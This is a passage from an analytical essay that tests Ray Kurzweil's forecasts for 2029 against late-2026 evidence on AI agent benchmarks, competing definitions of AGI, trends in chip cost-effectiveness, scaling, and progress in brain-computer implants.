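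Part of the discrepancy arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, whereas somebody who knows the particular system might be up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from the untidiness of real work. Lee notes that workplace tasks tend to depend on other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

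Naam also argues that progress on real tasks is far slower than forecasters expected. That conclusion is less secure, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability, as OpenAI itself warns. A doubling in seven months is also not slow.

### Paid work and research

Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much real freelance work AI can do from start to finish. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

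The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. These results predate Astra, which may well do better.

The rate of improvement is more impressive than the current level. If the odds of success kept growing as fast as they did over those eight months, the automation rate would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% that autumn. This projection rests on only two data points, and some of the gain came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its own work. The remaining projects are also likely to be harder. Even so, an automation rate of 16% is weak evidence that little will change by 2029.

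At present, though, the index is strong evidence against the more demanding definitions. It measures whether AI can match an ordinary paid professional, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires performance above the 90th percentile. An agent that fails five out of six projects by the lower standard is far from meeting the higher one.

Results on everyday computer work are better but uneven. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. Business Standard also cites OpenAI's scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step business processes. Artificial Analysis measured 69% on its own version of AutomationBench. A difference that large suggests the score depends heavily on the set-up.

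Research is another weak area, as METR's finding about AI-designed tests suggests. OpenAI's own staff consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. When OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come from, they mostly credited people. One researcher believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

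OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of research than at others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that AI still struggles to plan experiments, and that its seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

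There is much less evidence about physical work. AGI Society lists proposed tests of general intelligence that need a body, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed. Astra's scores on text and computer tasks don't show whether it can do physical work, since a model could know how to repair a pipe without being able to do it.

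### The argument that AGI is already here

The most serious case that AGI has arrived is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), which *Nature* published in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The group consists of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. (The linguist is Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests in San Diego.) They start from an informal definition of AGI, which Tree of Woe quotes in *Well, That Happened Fast* as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do."

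Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines' general intelligence as we judge other people's. We assume a stranger has it from ordinary conversation and become more confident as we see the person do harder things, rather than relying on one decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the group's three levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think LLMs have reached the first two levels and that demanding the third would be unfair.

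This is a good argument against holding machines to a higher standard than people. An adult who can't prove theorems or write code is still generally intelligent. The Riemann proof has since strengthened the case because it arguably belongs to the third level, although Alpöge and Claude produced it together.

The argument is weakest where it moves from hard examinations to "almost all cognitive tasks." An olympiad medal is good evidence that a person has many other abilities, because in people those abilities tend to go together. A human mathematician who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could also remember last week's meeting and learn a new job over the summer. These abilities don't go together in LLMs, so the same evidence supports a much weaker conclusion about them, and the other abilities have to be tested separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly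 concludes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 did not match a well-educated adult, because they fell short in some abilities.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence." Many people take AGI to mean a machine that could replace most office workers. Someone can accept that LLMs have general intelligence in the sense that a teenager does without accepting that they could replace those workers.

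Another objection is that it is misleading to compare LLMs with humans by their behaviour alone, because engineers built LLMs to predict text and know the principle on which they work, whereas human intelligence is a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands. Even if this is right about intelligence, it makes little difference to Kurzweil's forecasts of what machines would be able to do.

Gary Marcus rejects the claim more bluntly. R&D World reports that in an October 2025 lecture he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" and said the gains from making them larger had begun to fade. His claim about size looks weaker after a year of large gains on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, though not all of those gains came from larger models. But Marcus has committed himself to checkable standards. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with many others. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also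 proposed ten very different tasks, and they would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

The evidence for breadth also comes from several different systems. AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics came from an unreleased model, not from Astra. Fable 5 has the best freelance results, while Astra has the best ARC-AGI-3 result. A claim about human-level breadth should rest on what one system can do, because the comparison is with what one person can do.

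### Which readings could be met by the end of 2029

| Reading of "human-level" | Late November 2026 | By the end of 2029 | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: almost all cognitive tasks, judged by conversation and expert problems | Met by their own criteria | Already met, if at all | None; the dispute is about whether the criteria are adequate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the full range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities | Not met; GPT-5 scored 57 | Plausible | One model gets full marks, including for memories it forms after training |
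| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Plausible for computer work; doubtful if physical work counts | Agents working alone beat professionals on most of a large, representative sample of paid work |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not met | Possible, but "every" makes it hard | Blind comparisons with leading professionals; one clear human win refutes it |
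| Kurzweil, mental work only | Not met | Possible | Critics search for months and find no mental task that people can learn and the machine cannot |
| Kurzweil, taken literally | Not met | Unlikely | Robots also do unfamiliar manual jobs in ordinary homes as well as tradespeople |

The table's use of "plausible" depends a lot on whether AI speeds up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. But outsiders can't check that conclusion because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Naam cites two economists who think higher spending and other inputs account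 for much of the acceleration.

If METR is right, AI could improve greatly in three more years and could meet even the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi sees a substantial chance of AI that can do all digital tasks in 2027, but warns that some people now treat this as the default. He also notes that companies or governments might deliberately slow development. If progress does not accelerate much, the most likely result for 2029 is AI that does most well-defined computer work better than people but still needs them to decide what is worth doing.

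Memory and learning on the job seem the most important abilities to watch, because they matter for every reading in the table that AI has not yet met. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, proposes a test that would cover both in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In his Turing-AGI Test, a judge designs several days of work that the contestant has not seen before. The contestant might train as a call-centre operator, for example, and then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person with the same computer. Developers cannot prepare for the task in advance, as they can for a fixed benchmark. Passing on a single job would not establish breadth, but a machine that kept passing as different judges chose the work would satisfy most of what Kurzweil seems to have meant, apart from physical work such as the boiler example.

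## Whether AI came by the route the forecasts described

Machines could reach human-level intelligence by 2029 even if Kurzweil's argument for the date was wrong. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper until it matched the brain's speed, and brain scanning to supply the methods. Chip prices are a good test of the first expectation, and the history of LLMs is a good test of the second.

### What a brain would cost

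Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, already used the estimate of the brain's speed that he later gave in the bet, multiplying neurons by connections per neuron and by calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He considered this a "conservatively high" figure and noted that other estimates were between ten and a thousand times lower.

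Kurzweil based his price forecast on 1997, when $2,000 worth of neural-network chips could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. Doubling that every year until 2020 gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶, roughly his estimate for a human brain. He gave the price as $1,000, which strictly needs one more doubling. He expected an ordinary personal computer to reach the same capacity in 2025, because general-purpose calculations cost more. He forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2029.

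In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gave a range instead. He estimated that reproducing what each region of the brain does would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and simulating the fine detail inside every neuron about 10¹⁹. He was less consistent about prices. In a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, he forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2020 and the computing power of a thousand brains in 2030. But AI Impacts cites a passage in the 2005 book where he forecast only 10¹⁷ for $1,000 in the early 2030s. He may have had different kinds of chip in mind.

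### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expected prices to keep falling because of the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next. Any single technique improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off until another replaces it. He expected engineers to reach the limit of shrinking transistors on flat chips by 2019 and then move on to three-dimensional circuits.

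His mathematical model has two main quantities, the computing power that a fixed sum buys (V) and the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W). He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. More knowledge means faster growth in knowledge, so both quantities grow exponentially. He then adds exponentially growing spending on computers, which speeds up the learning. Solving his equations gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The general formula he prints is slightly wrong, because its exponent grows only with the square of time.) The curve he fitted to twentieth-century computers does have the right form:

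calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives about 2.5 billion in 2000, one brain around 2023, and about 60 brains in 2029. The 2029 figure is far short of the thousand in his 1999 book, but the essay also repeats his earlier estimates of one brain around 2020 and a thousand by 2030.

The acceleration matters a good deal to the argument. In Scientific American, Kurzweil wrote that computer speed per unit cost had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was by then doubling every year. If that pattern lasted, speed per unit cost should have kept doubling at least once a year since the article.

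### Testing the hardware forecast

Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1999 is roughly $2,000 now. That was the launch price of Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card released in January 2025, though shops have often charged much more. The card does about 10¹⁴ calculations a second at 32-bit precision, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes as about seven decimal places. It is about 16 times faster at 4-bit precision, where a number can have only 16 values.

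| | 32-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, calculations per second | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Shortfall against 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 190 times | About 12 times |
| Kurzweil's nearest date for matching one brain | 2025 | 2020 |
| Date if measured growth continues | About 2041 | About 2031 |

The two answers differ because circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller, so engineers can fit more of them on a chip. LLMs can use such imprecise numbers because they add up thousands of products at a time, and many of the rounding errors cancel.

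The 4-bit column seems the fairer test of Kurzweil's 2020 date because he was counting simple neural-network calculations, which in 2001 he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. The 32-bit column is closer to his forecast for an ordinary personal computer. Neither comparison is exact. Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two calculations, while Kurzweil arguably counted them as one, so the real shortfall may be twice as large. But Nvidia also advertises twice the 4-bit speed for networks in which half of the connection strengths are zero.

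The projected dates use different growth rates. For 4-bit calculations, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year. For 32-bit calculations, it uses a chart of Epoch data by Steven Ponce, in which the best consumer cards improved about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2022, or 39% a year. Even the 2031 date is for one brain. At 49% a year, the price of a good graphics card would not buy a thousand brains' worth of computing until the late 2040s.

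Kurzweil's forecast needed the cost-effectiveness of chips to grow 100% a year. Epoch AI's estimate has a plausible range of 36% to 66%, so even its upper end is much too slow. By launch price, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 2016 P100. Doubling every year from 2016 to 2025 would have made it 512 times as cost-effective, and Kurzweil's 2001 curve implies about 770 times. An older Epoch AI study of 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 found that cost-effectiveness at 32-bit precision doubled only about every two and a half years. Kurzweil's claim that the pace keeps increasing looks weakest, because doublings now take longer than he said they did in the 1990s.

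These figures also make the hardware look slightly better than it was, since Our World in Data notes that its series counts only purchase prices, not electricity, cooling or buildings. Kurzweil's memory forecast was even less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy a million billion bits (about 125,000 gigabytes) by 2023, but that much memory would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars at retail prices that year.

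Still, part of the law has held up. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that AI chips' speed at 16-bit precision rose by 36% a year, and that shorter number formats and circuits designed for neural networks brought further gains. Engineers found new methods as transistors became harder to shrink, as Kurzweil said they would, but these methods didn't keep computing on the curve he forecast. He also expected massively parallel computers that spend most of their time on neural-network calculations, which describes AI data centres well.

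Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected one to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed on the standard benchmark in June 2013.

The shortfall also depends on how fast the brain is, which nobody knows. Moravec, the roboticist from the Stanford symposium, started from the retina because engineers knew roughly how much computing similar image processing takes. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he scaled this up to the whole brain, got about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. If an instruction roughly equals one 32-bit calculation, the RTX 5090 reached his target on time. Kurzweil and Moravec were extrapolating similar trends, so their results differ mostly because their estimates of the brain's speed differ 200-fold.

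### Bigger budgets

AI researchers did not wait until $1,000 could buy the computing power of a human brain, a milestone in Kurzweil's forecasts. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks in 2012, was trained on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Ten years later, OpenAI trained GPT-4 at a cost of more than $100 million, according to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

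Epoch estimates that training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations for AlexNet and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, roughly 40 million times as many. If the computing power a dollar buys grew 49% a year, cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 54. The remaining factor, around 800,000, came from buying or renting far more chips, running them for longer and using them more efficiently. At 32-bit precision, a single RTX 5090 would need roughly 6,000 years to do GPT-4's training calculations, even if the model fitted in its memory.

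The broader trend is similar. Epoch has estimated that the computing used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, and the cost of training them by a factor of about 2.4. If total computing grows fourfold and chips improve by 49%, cheaper chips explain less than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending explains most of the rest.

Kurzweil accounted for spending, but in his 2001 model more spending helps engineers learn to make computers cheaper, which is different from a company spending $100 million to train one program. AI Impacts notes that in 2005 he expected the world's annual spending on computing to rise from over $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. That is a tenfold increase over 25 years, whereas the largest training budgets rose by a factor of tens of thousands in ten years. A graph of what $1,000 buys leaves out this growth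 in budgets, so it would have given a poor forecast of the computing available to AI researchers in 2022.

Cheaper chips were still essential. In 2008, consumer graphics cards gave about a hundredth as much performance per dollar, so training GPT-4 would have cost something like $10 billion. Probably no company would have paid that much for an unproven method.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing speed may also be more useful for estimating the computation needed to train an AI than for its original purpose. A brain that makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second makes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in its first 20 years, which is close to the estimated number used to train GPT-4. This could easily be a coincidence, since a calculation on a chip may not be equivalent to one in a synapse. GPT-4 also knew far more than a 20-year-old and lacked abilities that 20-year-olds have.

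Running a trained model takes much less computation. LLaMa-3.1-405B, given a persona prompt, won 56% of its games in Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests. It needs about 8 × 10¹¹ calculations for each token (a word or part of one). At ten tokens a second, faster than people type, it uses about 1/2,500 of the computing power Kurzweil estimated for the human brain. So brain-level hardware is not necessary for a convincing short conversation, though it may be for the wider abilities he forecast.

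### Brain scans or text

Kurzweil knew that fast hardware would not be enough. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that far fewer people by then doubted the hardware, but some still doubted the software. His answer was a "grand project" to reverse-engineer the brain, comparable to the effort to read the human genome.

His 1999 book explains how this might work. Researchers would freeze the brain of someone who had just died, or was about to, and map its connections by scanning one very thin layer at a time, scraping each away to expose the next. They would not need to copy the whole brain, because the circuits within a region repeat. A sample would show how the region processes information, and engineers could then improve the method and run it on much faster electronics. Eventually, better scanners would map the brains of living people.

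Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, while working on machine translation. They did not derive it from brain scans, and the knowledge in an LLM comes mainly from text that people wrote. No complete wiring map of a human brain exists. In 2024 researchers published one for an adult fruit fly, whose brain has about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many.

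Kurzweil has a partial defence. Artificial neural networks borrow their basic idea from the brain, which also learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In 1999 he called reverse engineering the brain only "one approach" and said there were many credible ways to reach human-level intelligence. One was to train massively parallel neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, after which they could read all the world's literature. He also wrote that "simple methods combined with heavy doses of computation" could solve a surprisingly wide range of problems, a view closer to how LLMs work than most people's in 1999.

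Kurzweil also had relevant experience from one of his companies, which trained a speech recogniser on thousands of hours of recordings. In his 2001 essay he noted that other computers could then download the learned patterns in seconds. Companies do much the same with LLMs, which they train for months and then copy.

But Kurzweil put more weight on the brain over time. By 2001 he was calling the copying of its design the "most compelling scenario," and in Edge's *The Singularity* he expected future computers to use models "which we will devise largely by understanding how the brain works." In 2005 he used the growth of brain scanning and brain modelling to justify his forecast of when the software would arrive. If brain research had stopped that year, his argument would have implied a long delay for human-level AI, but LLMs might well have arrived at about the same time.

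He also put reading at the wrong stage. In his account, engineers first build a machine that can understand language, and the machine then reads everything to acquire knowledge. LLMs learn to handle language by predicting enormous amounts of text. He foresaw that machines would read nearly everything, but not that this reading would largely replace the research he expected to come before it.

A smaller mismatch concerns the type of artificial neuron. In 2001 Kurzweil contrasted the mathematically simplified neurons of many existing networks with newer, highly detailed models. LLMs use the simplified kind, which better fits his 1999 view that simple artificial neurons could represent a piece of knowledge with as few as a thousand connections. The criticism that he got the mechanism wrong is therefore only partly fair to the 1999 book but largely right about the 2005 one.

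### Whether cheap computing was enough

Kurzweil's supporters can argue that the method hardly matters, because once computing was cheap enough, researchers were bound to find something that worked. Moravec made a version of this argument in 1998. He thought AI had stagnated for decades largely because researchers' computers had barely become more powerful, and that its abilities would improve as the hardware did.

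In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that could use more computing eventually beat attempts to build in human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which supports Kurzweil's argument about hardware. But the essay weakens his argument about software, because Sutton also warns against building in our ideas of how minds work. Copying the brain's methods region by region, as Kurzweil expected, looks rather like an example of that mistake.

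LLMs are the best evidence for the argument. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many connections as GPT-2 but a very similar design, and it could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that simply making such networks larger might continue to produce new abilities. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that each tenfold increase in computing, if used efficiently, reduced a model's error at predicting text by about 11%.

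This is a strong argument that computing was necessary, and that Kurzweil was right to watch it when many AI researchers did not. But it doesn't produce a date, because the scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word, not how low the error must be before a machine can pass the bet's Turing test or do any job a person can do.

The brain estimate was supposed to fill that gap, but it is too uncertain. Moravec's figure and the top of Kurzweil's 2005 range differ by a factor of 100,000. Kurzweil replied in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a factor of 100,000 shifts the dates by about 17 years. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch measured, it shifts them by about 29 years, longer than the period from his 1999 book to the present.

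It is also unclear which hardware has to match the brain. In 1999 Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to do it around 2010 and a $1,000 machine around 2020. He also wrote that the unused computing capacity on the internet already exceeded the capacity of a human brain. If total hardware were all that mattered, human-level AI could have arrived in 1999. He allowed about nine years after the $1,000 machine for software to catch up and pass the Turing test. But AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't support nine years over five or thirty.

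Software has improved quickly, though not because of neuroscience. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Kurzweil could not have predicted that rate from his graph. It is faster than chips were getting cheaper, although the researchers concluded that growth in computing had contributed more to the overall improvement.

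The timing also depended on who was willing to pay. Branwen described OpenAI's work on GPT-3 as a bet on scaling that better-funded laboratories had declined to make. If OpenAI had declined too, chip prices in 2020 would have been the same, but LLMs would probably have arrived later.

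## The forecasts about neural implants

AI companies can add computing power by buying more chips, but an implant has to survive in living tissue and satisfy a medical regulator. By late 2026, implants had enabled a small number of paralysed people to control computers or speak, and some blind people to read again. Kurzweil expected much more for 2029, including implants that improve the memory and reasoning of healthy people.

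### How a brain–computer interface works

A brain–computer interface (BCI) picks up the electrical activity of neurons through electrodes, small conductors in or near the brain. Each separate signal is called a channel, and each electrode usually provides one. An electrode inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can record individual neurons. Electrodes on the brain's surface, in a nearby blood vessel or outside the dura (the tough membrane around the brain) record the combined activity of many neurons, but surgeons can place them with less damage.

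Software called a decoder then works out what the person is trying to do. To train it, researchers ask a paralysed person to try to say a known sentence or move a cursor to a known target, and record the neural activity during each attempt. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound the user is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

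All of this is reading from the brain. Writing to it means making neurons fire with electric current, and it works best where scientists know how the neurons encode information. Neighbouring points on the retina correspond to neighbouring points in the scene, and position along the cochlea, the spiral of the inner ear, corresponds to pitch. Deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease also send current into the brain, but their repetitive pulses carry no information. Nobody has a comparable map for memories or chains of reasoning, so extra electrodes alone would not produce the implants Kurzweil forecast for them.

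### Hearing and sight

Kurzweil's forecast about cochlear implants was the closest to already being true when he made it. In a cochlear implant, a microphone sends sound to a processor, which drives electrodes in the inner ear that stimulate the auditory nerve. US regulators approved the first one in 1984, and by 2022 surgeons had implanted about a million worldwide. Many recent models also stream phone calls and music, which provides part of the network connection he described.

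Kurzweil expected cochlear implants to be everywhere, but a million implants is about one for every 8,000 people. The operation can destroy any remaining natural hearing, and around 20 electrodes are a crude substitute for thousands of sensory cells, so somebody who hears well would probably end up hearing worse. Wireless earphones give that person the same connection for much less money and without surgery. People did want to be online through their ears, as Kurzweil predicted, but they didn't need an implant for it.

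Kurzweil also expected people to wear displays in their eyes. The PRIMA implant roughly fits that description. It is a 378-pixel chip that surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration. Glasses with a camera project the scene onto the chip in near-infrared light, and each pixel turns the light into pulses of current that stimulate the surviving cells. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no battery or cable.

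*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reported on 38 people who received the implant in five European countries. After a year, 32 were available for testing, and 26 of them could read at least 10 more letters on an eye chart than before. The average gain was 25.5 letters. Telescopes and other magnifying aids typically give people about 12 letters, though the trial had no control group for a direct comparison. At home, 27 of the 32 could use the device to read letters, numbers or words.

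The restored sight is still coarse. Without magnification, average acuity was about 20/417, which means seeing from 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see from 417 feet. The better eye-chart scores depended on electronic zoom. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about daily life did not improve, although Holz and colleagues think the questionnaire may be too insensitive for people who see so little. Half of the 38 participants had at least one serious complication, mostly soon after surgery, and none was life-threatening.

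PRIMA now has a CE mark, which allows its manufacturer, Science Corporation, to sell it in 30 European countries. According to New Atlas' *Wireless retinal implant approved for sale across 30 countries*, the Stanford professor Daniel Palanker had the idea in 2005, so it took about 21 years to become a product. Science Corp. was still seeking US approval when it announced the European launch in July 2026. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company raised the money in November to expand in Europe and prepare for a US launch. PRIMA's 378 pixels offer people with healthy eyes nothing that a phone doesn't already do far better.

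### High-bandwidth links to the brain

Several groups are now testing brain implants in people, and the devices differ widely in how many electrodes they have and where surgeons put them.

| Device | Electrodes | Position | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | Inside the cortex | More than 30 participants by November 2026 |
| BrainGate2 speech implant | 256 | Inside the cortex | One man, for nearly two years |
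| Paradromics Connexus | Up to 1,684 | Inside the cortex | Safety testing began in 2024 |
| Precision Neuroscience | 1,024 | On the brain's surface | Under evaluation |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a vein beside the motor cortex | Four people in its SWITCH study |
| Neuracle NEO | 8 | Outside the dura | 36 procedures; approved in China |

The counts for Neuralink, Paradromics and Precision come from the review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*. The count for Synchron comes from *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians.

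Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) have improved most clearly in speech. In 2023 the paper *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported that a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement, could communicate at 62 words per minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words per minute. The decoder got 23.8% of the words wrong.

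Three years later, Card and colleagues reported far better accuracy in a man with ALS, who used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He averaged 56 words per minute and kept a full-time job. The main accuracy figure, over 99%, comes from tests in which he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, at about 31 words per minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which he found less tiring, he reached about 50 words per minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

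Everyday conversation was harder. He marked 53% of his sentences as exactly right and 26% as mostly correct, and he corrected another 13% himself. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, because wires ran from his brain through the skin to computers on a cart.

People can also type through a BCI by trying to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one of the two participants reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

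Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has the largest group of users with electrodes inside the cortex. Reuters reported that it had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. By November it had more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Participants use the implants to control computers, phones and robotic arms. Neuralink claims a record of 11.32 bits per second for cursor control. This rate is based on how quickly and accurately a person selects targets on a screen. Selecting the correct square out of 1,024 every second would be about 10 bits per second.

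A healthy person with a mouse manages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of Neuralink's own posts. If these figures are right, the best Neuralink user, who cannot move their hands, can control a cursor about as well as a healthy person with a mouse. In a trial independent of Neuralink, the man in Card and colleagues' study managed 2.9 bits per second with electrodes in a speech area of the brain. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that is the rate at which the device collected information in a benchmark test, so it isn't comparable with a patient's speed.

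China has moved fastest on approval. In March 2026 its regulator approved the NEO brain implant for people aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp with their fingers because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. The implant detects when the user wants to grasp something and inflates a glove that closes the hand. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports that all the trial patients improved to some degree. Arora's (2026) *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink* notes that NEO has only eight sensors. A BCI can therefore be useful and win approval with very low bandwidth. Qi's (2026) *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* reports that a more ambitious Chinese implant, from NeuroXess, entered fast-track review in July.

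Synchron also gave up bandwidth for safety. Its surgeons thread a stent with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck, which avoids opening the skull. Four people with severe paralysis used the implant at home for everyday digital tasks for up to a year, with no serious adverse events from it, according to *Technological Advances and Medical Applications of Implantable Electronic Devices*.

These results partly support Kurzweil's forecast of direct neural pathways, but the pathways are not yet "perfected." Neuralink has only now received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes that the company has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial could finish. Approval for some paralysed patients by the end of 2029 seems possible if the trial goes well.

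### How long it would take to reach a million channels

If the brain has 100 billion neurons, as Kurzweil estimates, a million channels would still be only one for every 100,000 neurons. Reaching a million from Neuralink's 1,024 would take about ten doublings (1,024 × 2¹⁰ = 1,048,576), so the date depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

| Time per doubling | Where the rate comes from | A million channels, counting from 2024 |
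|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Growth in the number of neurons that scientists can record at once | 2094 |
| About 6 years | Human implants, from 96 electrodes in 2004 to 1,024 in 2024 | About 2083 |
| 2 years | A pace like that of computer chips | 2044 |
| About 10 months | Neuralink's reported plans | About 2033 |
| 6 months | What a million by 2029 would require | 2029 |

The seven-year figure is the historical rate that the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published in 2011. The six-year figure starts from the first BrainGate patient. According to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*, a second-hand source, Neuralink plans to reach more than 3,000 channels by 2026, 10,000 by 2027 and 25,000 by 2028. As of early December 2026, no headline on Neuralink's list of updates mentioned a 3,000-channel implant in a person, so the company may already be behind.

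The useful speed of implants has also grown slowly. In 2017, Stanford researchers recorded 3.7 bits per second from their best participant, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The increase to 11.32 bits per second in 2026 means speed doubled about every five and a half years. This comparison is rough because the records come from different groups, but the pace is much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil expected of computers.

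More channels might still reveal more about the brain. In a January 2026 preprint, Neuralink reported that estimates of the complexity of motor cortex activity keep rising as researchers record more neurons. It is less clear that users would benefit, since the man in Card and colleagues' study spoke at 56 words per minute with a quarter as many electrodes as a Neuralink implant has.

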